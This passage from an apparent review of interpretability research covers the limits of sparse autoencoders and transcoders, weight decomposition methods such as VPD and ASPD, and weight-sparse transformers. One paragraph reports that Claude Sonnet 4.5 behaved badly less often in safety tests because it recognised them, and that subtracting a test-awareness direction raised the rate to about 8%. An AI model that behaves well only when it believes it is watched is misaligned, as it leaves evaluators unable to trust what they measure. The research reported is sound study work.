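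Sparsity can also favour the wrong units. In another of their examples, a model represents red and blue squares and circles, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder can describe each object with two active features, such as "red" and "square", or with one, "red square". Training favours the second description because it is sparser. Sparsity can instead favour separate properties. If three properties from each of two sets are present at once, describing them separately takes six features, while describing their combinations takes nine. In either case, the activations alone do not determine which description matches the later computation.

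The most technical example is a layer of ten neurons that approximates x². The next step uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, the weighted sum of neurons that approximates x². The other nine dimensions are by-products of the calculation. Only the output weights distinguish the useful direction, so an autoencoder trained on the ten activations has no basis for singling it out. In this case a researcher could look at those weights. But a real layer might compute 80,000 such functions with 40,000 shared neurons, and the by-products would then be mixed with the useful directions of other functions. Many by-products might look meaningful in a list of example texts, because each is active roughly when its function is in use.

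One commenter on the post replied that a researcher can change a feature during a run and see whether the output changes as expected. This kind of intervention, which includes the Texas swap, can rule out a pattern that has no effect on the output, but Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that it cannot distinguish a true unit of the model from a direction that is only close to one.

Another commenter argued that "red square" is still useful to know about, even if the model treats red and square separately, because the purpose is to translate the model into human concepts. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same defence would apply to the raw neurons, which represent the activations without error. They thought the whole task was to work out how the later computation divides things up. They also agreed that their post contains no conclusive argument, and pointed out that they had used "may" in the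 title.

The commenter's point has some force for readable explanations in the sense used here. A description in terms of red squares could predict the model's outputs well, but it would need more rules than one in terms of colour and shape, and it could fail on a blue triangle if the autoencoder had never seen one.

### A transcoder can learn a different mechanism

Transcoders use more information than autoencoders, since they are trained to predict a layer's output from its input. But a transcoder is a different kind of function from the layer it replaces, with many more units and a training penalty that keeps most of them inactive. Ameisen and colleagues note that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might behave differently from the layer on other inputs.

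Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

|x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on varied random inputs easily learns the correct mechanism. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The correct mechanism needs three active features for p, while a single feature that detects the whole pattern and outputs it incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The transcoder learned such a feature, even though the original network processes p like any other input.

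The two mechanisms produce the same output for p but different outputs for nearby inputs. For example, a feature that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs gives the correct output for p. If the second input rises to 1.1, this feature raises all three outputs to 1.1, while the original network changes only the second output.

Olah's proposed remedy adds a term to the loss that penalises the transcoder when its outputs respond to small changes in the input differently from the original layer's. This removed the memorised feature, but some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and expects that an exact match would be undesirable in real models, where superposition adds responses that no one would want to reproduce.

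Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small logical network with a known mechanism to show that the transcoder can turn a chain of several steps into a sum of one-step connections. Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar when a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Separate transcoders for each layer showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, and the cross-layer version merged them all into the first layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it would hide any interaction between the Copenhagen and Denmark features along the way. In the Dallas example, this flaw casts more doubt on the direct path from Dallas to Austin than on the path through Texas, because the transcoder tends to remove intermediate steps and the swap confirmed the Texas step.

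Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness more generally by making the same change to the activations of the original model and of the corrected replacement, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The differences grew substantially over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately but did no better on this test, and were slightly worse in some respects. A falling reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is getting closer to the model's mechanism.

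### Splitting, absorption and missing features

As a dictionary grows, a general feature tends to split into several specific ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the transcoder got bigger. A specific feature can also take over part of a general one's role, which is called absorption. For example, a general feature for US cities might then respond to every city except New York and Los Angeles.

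Someone who wants broad concepts can choose a small dictionary, but it will capture less of the model. Grouping features by hand, as in the Dallas graph, avoids that choice but relies on a person's judgement about what belongs together. So the vocabulary of the explanation comes partly from the researcher. The explanation can still be right, just as a map can be right when it shows countries but not streets, but a feature in the dictionary need not be a unit of the model.

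Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders find the right features when those features are known in advance. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations by adding up random directions, on average 20 at a time, from a set of 3,200. When every direction was equally common, three of four leading designs reached an explained variance of about 0.67 (1 would be perfect reconstruction) but recovered almost none of the directions, with one design finding only three. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

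TopK's near-perfect result shows that the method can work when the data suits it. When some directions were much rarer than others, as seems to be the case in language models, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Despite this difference, all four designs reconstructed the activations about equally well, with scores of about 0.71.

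### Readable features in random networks

If features reflect what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should yield worse features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were those where the feature was active.

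In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. A control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared scored close to chance.

Random weights leave the input's structure recognizable. If an activation is a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a mixture of new directions with the same coefficients z. A feature for the word "serendipitous" can therefore appear in the activations of a network that has learned nothing about the word.

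Heap and colleagues found that features of the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those of the trained models responded to a wider range in later layers. They claim only that the usual scores do not measure what training adds, not that autoencoders miss it. A label can therefore correctly predict when a feature is active even if the model does nothing useful with that feature.

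Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the autoencoder instead. They used trained language models, but held part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values. In one version, the feature directions never changed. In another, they could move only slightly. In a third, the weights that determine when a feature responds stayed fixed, apart from the threshold. These versions came close to normal autoencoders on four common tests:

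| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results from the partly random autoencoders weaken the inference from a successful edit to a correct set of features. An edit can work when the chosen features together carry the right information, even if none of them is a unit that the model uses. The Texas swap therefore supports the claim that Haiku represents the state, but it is much weaker evidence that Haiku computes with the particular features in the graph. The results do not show that ordinary features are arbitrary, since the partly random autoencoders still learned something when training adjusted whatever was not fixed.

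### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised in ways the detector had not seen in training. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations fitted to labelled examples. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets with different disguises.

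The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar examples. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A detector that used about 20 features did well on familiar examples but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed about half of the gap. A linear probe given only the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one given the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

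*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports a similar result across a wider range of detection tasks. Autoencoders performed best on some datasets, but adding them to simpler methods did not consistently improve results.

For someone who wants to explain the model, the lost information is a more serious finding than the linear probe's better performance, because a probe can detect harmful requests without showing how the model handles them. Smith and colleagues also allow that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, the probe combines many concepts, and the autoencoder should not contain a single feature for harmful intent.

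The Google DeepMind team reduced its work on autoencoders. In December 2025, its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported a further shift, from complete reverse engineering to problems whose solution can be measured on current models. The reasons it gives include that reconstruction error shows no sign of going away, that models compensate for ablations, and that modern systems act over many steps with outside tools.

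In Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a partial understanding of the model's activations was enough to uncover bad behaviour that the tests had missed. The rate of bad behaviour had dropped to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did not work better.

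Peng, Movva and colleagues defend a narrower use of the method in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. The negative results mostly concern concepts that researchers had chosen in advance and could collect labelled examples of. Autoencoders may be more useful for finding concepts that nobody had thought to look for. Google DeepMind largely agrees, and credits autoencoders with helping to reveal planning in poems and a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model.

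Others object to the new standard itself. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked how Newton or Darwin could have supplied one. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum essay, warns that if researchers judge every method by its performance against simple alternatives, they will keep the methods that improve a score, whether or not those methods produce understanding.

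The DeepMind team describes complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and does not say it is impossible. After working on it for years, the team changed direction based on a judgement about where researchers' time does the most good. That judgement counts against finding a full explanation soon, but has little bearing on whether one exists.

### Curved representations

A dictionary treats each feature as a direction that is more or less active. This suits a property such as "legal text" better than it suits a quantity. Suppose a model has to track a number from 1 to 100. Giving each number its own direction takes 100 dimensions. Placing them all along a straight line takes only one, but any weighted sum of the activations is then highest at one end of the line, so later parts of the model can't use such a sum to single out 41. A curve that bends through a few dimensions avoids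 both problems, because each point on it can have a weighted sum that is highest there.

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in the current line as a position along a curve in a low-dimensional part of its activation space. The model uses this count to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. Sparse features cover overlapping stretches of the curve, so one feature is active when the line has few characters so far and another when it has more. Attention heads compare the count with the line width by turning one curve relative to another.

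The feature description and the geometric description are both readable, but the geometric one is shorter. "The position on this curve is the number of characters so far" replaces a list of features and all the connections between them. The circles in the modular-addition networks are a similar case. An accurate list of features for "numbers around 30" and "numbers around 40" could still leave a reader unaware that the network adds angles.

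An autoencoder may also cut a curve into the wrong pieces. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a dictionary that divides a curve into 500 segments, while the model itself uses 100 directions, spaced widely in most places and closely where precision matters. According to Olah, cutting a curve into many accurate pieces makes the explanation less simple and the model harder to understand, but it does not make the explanation false. If the pieces also differ from those that later layers use, the explanation is less faithful to the model as well.

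In May 2026 Goodfire, an interpretability company, published several papers on this geometry. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, by Bhalla and colleagues, addresses the question in its title. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, by Wurgaft and colleagues, is about changing a model's behaviour by moving its activations along a curve. Such steering can be a demanding test of whether the model uses the curve. If moving an activation by the distance that stands for ten characters makes the model break the line ten characters earlier, the model uses the curve, and it is not just a pattern in the recordings.

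### Putting activations into words

Some methods have a language model describe an activation in ordinary language instead of using a dictionary. Patchscopes copies an activation from one run of a model into a second run whose prompt asks for a description, then takes the model's continuation as the answer. LatentQA fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations it receives as input. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers both and treats models that interpret themselves as a separate research direction, with its own procedures for checking the models' reports.

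Such descriptions can express things that a list of features cannot, such as how two people in a story are related. They also remove one of the usual checks. When a feature matches no recognisable concept, researchers can tell that something is wrong, but a language model writes a fluent sentence whether or not the activation supports it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model may describe thoughts the original model never had. The describing model is also a large network with unexplained weights.

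A researcher can still test the description without understanding the model that wrote it. If the description of an activation is "Texas", replacing that activation with one described as "California" should change the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". The researcher can also have a separate network rebuild the activation from the description alone and measure how much is missing. Passing both tests would show that the description captures what the activation contains on that input. To explain the weights, the researcher would also need a rule for how the model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" that holds for untested cities.

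## Decomposing the weights of trained language models

In 2026, two groups tried to interpret the weights of entire small language models. Turner, Wu and Batson at Anthropic multiplied a one-layer model's matrices together to get every direct connection between its parts (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the matrices of a four-layer model into about 10,000 simple pieces (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). Both groups could explain many individual connections or pieces, but neither produced a description short enough for a person to follow as a whole.

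### Every connection in a one-layer model

Turner, Wu and Batson studied the model in which "IN" favours "utions". The model has 2.9 million weights, four attention heads and an MLP layer. It has no rescaling step, so each output score is the sum of the contributions to it. The researchers replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added a correction for whatever the transcoder missed.

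This leaves 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions in the text, 4,096 features and 4,096 output scores. The direct effect of one of these units on another is a virtual weight, and multiplying the matrices that lie between them gives its value. There are six families:

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|
| Token or position to output | 21 |
| Feature to output | 17 |
| Token or position to feature | 21 |
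| Token or position to output, through a head | 84 |
| Token or position to feature, through a head | 84 |
| Pairs of tokens or positions, setting where a head attends | 105 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of weights in the model. Training cannot set these connections independently because they all pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Suppose two tokens have vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.5. An output that reads along the first token's vector and receives 4 points from that token also receives 2 points from the second, whether or not that improves the predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

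Interference makes even a correct prediction hard to interpret. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts that "E" follows "IN". The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention heads give theirs to "ely", and the MLP layer gives its to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score. Researchers therefore need a way to tell which connections reflect something the model has learned about text.

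### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson score each connection in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the connection changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a connection of strength w to an output token, it is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the output token. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the connection.

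Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the researchers remove the connection. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, measured in units called nats. Removing a connection to an output changes the loss at one position by

log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw)))

plus sw if the output token is the correct one. A positive average means that the connection helps.

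A connection with a strength of 2 from a token that is present (s = 1) has an effectiveness of ½ × 4 × 0.16 = 0.32 at a position where the model gives the target a probability of 0.2. If the probability is only 0.0001, the same connection has an effectiveness of 0.0002. At a probability of 0.2, removing the connection raises the loss by an average of 0.31 nats if the target is correct a quarter of the time. If the target is correct only 5% of the time, removing it lowers the average loss by 0.09 nats, so the connection is harmful.

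The connection from "IN" to "utions" can only do harm, since "utions" is never the correct continuation. It does little harm because other paths keep the probability of "utions" very low. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective connections from "IN". The connection to "T" ranks first by effectiveness and the one to "E" second, and the others near the top also lead to plausible continuations in capitals.

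Some large virtual weights are informative. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its strongest connections correctly favour the Chinese full stop and the byte codes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French words has its strongest connections to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking connections by effectiveness moves the Arabic ones down the list, although some harmful connections remain near the top.

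Another feature is active on line breaks inside blocks of declarations in computer code. Its useful signal comes from attention to earlier pieces of code, such as "public". Its largest positive connections come from positions, but these have little net effect because positions also affect the feature through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Strong negative connections from other kinds of white space keep the feature inactive everywhere except at line breaks. The researchers used the effectiveness scores to find these negative connections.

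### How many connections the model needs

Turner, Wu and Batson removed connections in order, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. For comparison, the model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing evenly among all the tokens would give 8.32. Keeping only 1% of the connections, about as many as the model has weights, made the predictions much worse.

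Most of the expanded description is therefore unnecessary, but the remaining 15% is still about 50 million connections. To find out whether a better ranking could shorten the list, the researchers picked 7,765 connections at random and measured how much each one helped over a billion tokens of text. On average, 47.6% of them helped and 12.7% had no effect. Many of the helpful effects were too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of percent of the sample clearly helped.

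The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the connections provide 90% of the total benefit, counting only helpful ones, and that 13.6% provide 99%. Even 2.4% would be about 8 million connections, in a model with 2.9 million weights. Finding them would require measuring the helpfulness of every connection, which takes a lot of computation even for a model this small. The estimates also ignore interactions between connections, and removing many together may do more damage than the sum of their individual effects.

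### The choice of units

Turner, Wu and Batson think they described the model in the wrong units, or basis. The same computation can take many connections in one basis and few in another. Suppose each of 100 French word endings makes each of 100 French word beginnings more likely. In terms of tokens, this takes 10,000 connections. With a unit for "French" between the endings and the beginnings, it takes only 200. All 10,000 token connections may be helpful, so no ranking of them would reveal the smaller set.

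The researchers suggest languages and parts of speech as possible units of this kind. They also had reason to doubt the units they used, because several transcoder features respond to unrelated things and the four attention heads probably do too. They expect no other way of ranking connections would do much better in this basis, but they don't conclude that the model lacks a short description.

Their results do not show that a better basis exists, because a model with no short description would also have many helpful connections. But researchers could use the scores to recognise a better basis, in which they could discard the vast majority of connections with little loss and read the few that remained.

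### Rank-one pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues use training to search for the units, and they look for them in the weights themselves. Bushnaq had earlier co-written a critique of relying on activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and a remainder:

W = Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, so it reads from one direction, V_c, and writes to one direction, U_c. Given an activation vector x, it computes the number V_c · x and adds that multiple of U_c to the output. The method can use more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate computations that share dimensions.

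A matrix can be split in many ways into pieces that add up to it exactly, so an exact sum is not enough to make the pieces meaningful. For example, a 2-by-2 matrix that copies its input unchanged can be split into a piece that copies the first number and a piece that copies the second, which turns (3, 1) into (3, 0) + (0, 1). It can also be split into pieces that copy the parts of the input along the two diagonals, which gives (2, 2) + (1, −1). VPD favors the split that needs the fewest pieces on each input. If every input lies on one of the two diagonals, the second split needs only one piece per input.

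The same researchers had developed two earlier versions with colleagues. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) used components that each took up as much memory as the whole model. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced the rank-one pieces and tested them with random ablations. Both papers dealt mainly with toy models, though another team later applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried random ablations alone on language models, carefully chosen ablations could make the predictions worse than random.

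### What the method must be able to remove

A separate network gives each piece a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1 at every token position. The researchers then multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays in full. A piece with an importance of 0 can stay, disappear or shrink by any amount. The model's output should hardly change, whatever combination of values r takes across the pieces.

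This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant pieces together. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. VPD must therefore count both as important.

VPD's requirement also rules out a trivial solution, in which someone could invent a piece for each training text that produces the right output, and mark it as the only important piece for that text. These pieces would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly without describing how the model works. The requirement rules this out because the pieces invented for other texts may stay switched on, which would spoil the output.

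If the rule holds, explanations of single texts can also be combined into an explanation of the model. The pieces needed for one text, together with those needed for another, should still give the right output on both texts. Attribution graphs, which cover one prompt at a time, have no such guarantee.

The training loss adds up five terms, each with its own weighting:

| Term | What it penalises |
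|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimiser chooses the most damaging values of r |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the values of r are random |
| Importance minimality | Having many important pieces at a position |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important at many positions |
| Remainder | The size of Δ, the part of the matrix outside the pieces |

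Importance minimality adds up g^p over all pieces and positions. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a count of the important pieces. Frequency minimality multiplies each piece's share of that sum by log₂(1 + n), where n is roughly the number of positions in the batch at which the piece is important. A piece that is important at 512 positions adds 512 × log₂ 513, or about 4,609, to the penalty. Two pieces that are each important at 256 positions add about 4,099 together. Splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs can therefore lower the penalty. The researchers chose this formula largely by trial and error, and they write that the field lacks a general measure of how simple a piece is.

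### The pieces of a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 67 million weights on a large collection of English text and code. More than half of the weights are in the table of token vectors. They decomposed only the other 24 matrices, which have about 28 million weights. The method had room for 38,912 pieces but used only 9,972. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, were important at any one position.

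Many pieces have an obvious role. In one attention layer, for example, one piece is for the word "it", another for conjunctions such as "and" and "or", and another for the titles and introductions of texts. To test this more systematically, the researchers gave a language model several texts in which a piece was important and one in which it was not, and asked the model to find the odd one out. After they discarded importance values below 0.1, VPD's pieces scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders.

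The full list of pieces is no shorter than the model. Each piece has either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so the pieces in use contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. For an individual input, however, a reader needs to consider only about 205 pieces per position.

Identifying the 205 pieces that matter requires the network that assigns importance, which has more than 500 million weights, judging by its published dimensions. A person could predict the model's behavior without that network only if the descriptions of the pieces were accurate about when each one matters. A language model wrote these labels, in about eight words each, and the researchers did not test whether they are good enough for that.

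The pieces reproduce the model's predictions imperfectly:

| Pieces kept, without the remainder | Loss in nats | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces in full | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier stage of its training. For example, the original model reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training. The measure is harsh because models learn most of what they know early and then improve slowly. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the probability of the correct token by about a fifth. An earlier sparse autoencoder recovered 10% when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. By that standard, 8% to 27% for a whole model is good,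 though the two models may not be comparable. But the 205 important pieces leave out a substantial part of what the model learned.

### Comparison with transcoders

VPD seems to avoid the feature splitting that occurs in larger dictionaries. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition, allowing half to four times as many pieces. The number in use, as counted for this test, stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. The ablation rule explains the difference. If VPD replaced one general piece with several near-copies and marked only one as important, the others could stay on and make the output too large.

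VPD does not find the same pieces each time, even though the number of pieces is stable. When the researchers changed only the random starting values, the best-matching pieces from two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.28. Standard single-layer transcoders scored 0.81 on a related measure that compares features instead of whole pieces.

VPD also reproduced the MLP layers better than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active units. Much of that advantage came from training on the model's final output. Transcoders trained the same way could do better than VPD, but only when tested under the conditions they were trained in. Their added loss grew by a factor of 3 to 20 when the researchers switched their inputs between the original activations and ones that already contained errors from earlier layers. The transcoders had apparently learned to correct one another's errors,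 which the original layers do not do. VPD's added loss stayed between about 0.3 and 0.4 nats in every test.

### Attention computations that span several heads

Studies of attention usually take the head as the unit, although Luger and colleagues suspected that some computations are spread over several heads. VPD's pieces can show this, because a piece of a query or key matrix covers every head in the layer. For a given head, the attention score between positions i and j becomes a sum over pairs of pieces:

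s_ij ≈ Σ_c Σ_d (V_c · x_i) (U_c · R U_d) (V_d · x_j)

Here c runs over the query pieces and d over the key pieces. The matrix R depends on the distance between the two positions. The middle factor depends only on the weights and that distance, so a researcher can calculate how strongly two pieces interact before running the model on any text.

In the model's second layer, one query piece and one key piece are important at nearly every position. In several of the six heads, their calculated interaction is strongest at short distances. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces made almost no difference. Studying each head separately would have identified one "previous-token head", which puts about 60% of its attention on the token before, but missed the other heads' contribution.

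The same query piece also interacts with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. This time the heads cover different distances, with one attending to boundaries many tokens back and others to nearer ones. The position of the last boundary could help the model close a bracket or continue a list, but the researchers did not trace how later layers use this information.

A third computation links verbs such as "is" and "seems" to an earlier "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". It happens mainly in one head and to a lesser extent in another. A verb late in a text can also attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence, a kind of mistake that a simple label for the computation would leave out.

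### Small circuits that look complete

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how pieces in different layers work together on single prompts. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Along one route, the information that the princess is female reaches the position of "lost". Another route detects the verb and makes pronouns more likely. Removing one piece at the end of the first route changes the model's top prediction to "his".

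The researchers found that the smallest set of pieces that could predict "her" by themselves had six members. With only those six, the probability of "her" was 0.895, well above the full model's. The same six also predicted "her" after "The lady lost". This would be a great success by the standards of many circuit studies, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when an optimiser could restore any mixture of the other pieces. The six pieces favour "her" but do not suppress the parts of the model that favour other words.

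When the search included the adversary, it found a circuit of 150 pieces. Even this circuit was incomplete, because the worst mixture still lowered the probability to 0.443. This result casts doubt on small circuits found by ordinary ablation, including those that outperform the model they are supposed to explain. The researchers did not try to explain all 150 pieces.

These graphs also leave out how the pieces interact through the nonlinear neurons of the MLP layers. Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete because nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph. VPD therefore explains more about what the matrices read and write than about what the neurons do with the result.

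### Changing the model by hand

A successful edit gives more direct evidence that at least some pieces do what their descriptions say. One piece in the model's third layer is important when text such as ":" begins an emoticon, but hardly ever when it has another use. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the direction that this piece writes with the direction that raises the score of "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The researchers used the explanation to identify which weights to change, and the edit involved no training.

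The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a matrix from examples. With 947 examples, LoRA produced the change with fewer side effects than the hand edit. With only 10, it did better than the hand edit on the text around emoticons but disturbed unrelated text more. The researchers say they picked this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so the result does not show how often such an edit would work.

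### Ablations that break the decomposition

The most serious evidence against the decomposition comes from its own central requirement. To test it, the researchers let an optimiser adjust the unimportant pieces over a number of steps, looking for the values that changed the output most across 128 texts. They measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
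|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the model's weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces nearly destroys the model's predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. A model with features in superposition contains many circuits that are inactive on a given input but still add a little noise. This noise is harmless while its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If an optimiser removes only the negative contributions, the positive ones add up to a large error. Requiring robustness to such removals would count nearly every circuit as important on every input. Worst-case errors caused the same difficulty for the compact proofs about small networks.

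The argument is sound, but it doesn't fully excuse these results. The researchers had already made the optimiser use one setting per piece, shared across every position in all 128 texts, so that it would expose systematic faults instead of noise in single inputs. With tens of thousands of settings to adjust, it may still have exploited some noise, and the test cannot separate the effects of noise from those of systematic faults.

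The researchers suggest requiring robustness only to ablations that someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model. They also think a substantially more robust decomposition is possible, but they do not know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single texts to combine into an explanation of the whole model. Until this is known, the decomposition provides well-supported accounts of particular pieces, but it remains uncertain which pieces are unnecessary for a given input.

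### Follow-up work on larger models

Decomposing only the part of a model that matters for a chosen set of texts, as Bushnaq and colleagues had proposed, can reduce the compute required. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to do this. The method keeps the adversarial ablations but alternates between the chosen texts and other texts, and it penalizes important pieces twice as heavily on the other texts.

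Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on single matrices from larger models. On a matrix from Gemma-2 2B, a language model asked to pick the odd one out of five examples was right 20% of the time, no better than chance. The pieces were also active on many of the same tokens. Cao and colleagues blame VPD's reliance on the model's final output, which gives weak guidance about a matrix many layers earlier. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output, and it scored 62%. Adding that objective to VPD improved its pieces, but they were still less readable than ASPD's.

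The developers of a rival method made this comparison, and it covers only one matrix in each model, whereas VPD's original test decomposed every layer together. Still, it suggests that finding readable pieces in a four-layer model does not guarantee finding them in a larger one.

ASPD ties each piece to a feature learned from the model's activations. In GPT-2 small, it recovered pieces for several known steps of the indirect-object circuit, including detecting the repeated name and copying the other one. It also worked on a matrix from Qwen-3 8B, a model more than 100 times the size of the one Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed.

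But the link to activations brings back the risk that the units reflect patterns in the data that the model ignores. Cao and colleagues also left out VPD's ablation requirement because it had mixed or negative effects on their results. Without it, ASPD can learn pieces that reproduce a matrix's output on recorded texts only when the method switches on the right ones.

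## Models trained to have readable weights

Ordinary training does nothing to make weights readable, so methods that split up an existing model's matrices have to search for readable units afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained small language models with nearly all their weights held at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections to trace. One circuit they found has just nine connections. But these models need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, and a later study found that the method used to extract the circuits can give misleading results.

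### Training with few connections

After each training step, the program keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the share that may be nonzero falls over roughly the first half. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The researchers also limit the activations at many points, so that about a quarter are nonzero.

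Besides shortening the list of weights, the zeros make a single dimension of the residual stream more likely to mean something. Researchers can rotate an ordinary model's residual stream freely, but rotating a weight-sparse model's would fill in most of the zeros, so the training rule favours some choices of dimensions over others. A concept spread over many dimensions would also take many connections to read, and each neuron has only a few. Leo Gao, the paper's first author, writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is also a straightforward way to rule out interference weights.

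Gao and colleagues trained their models on computer-generated Python code, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two completions. In one task, the model has to choose whether `.add` or `+=` should follow a variable's name, based on whether earlier code made the variable a set or a string.

For each task, they prune the model to the smallest circuit that can still perform it. The circuit's nodes are single neurons, single entries of a head's query, key or value vectors, and points where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. The pruning program learns an on-off switch for every node, and switching a node off fixes its value at its average over the training text. The program searches for the fewest nodes that keep the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds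 to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%.

### Closing quotes and counting brackets

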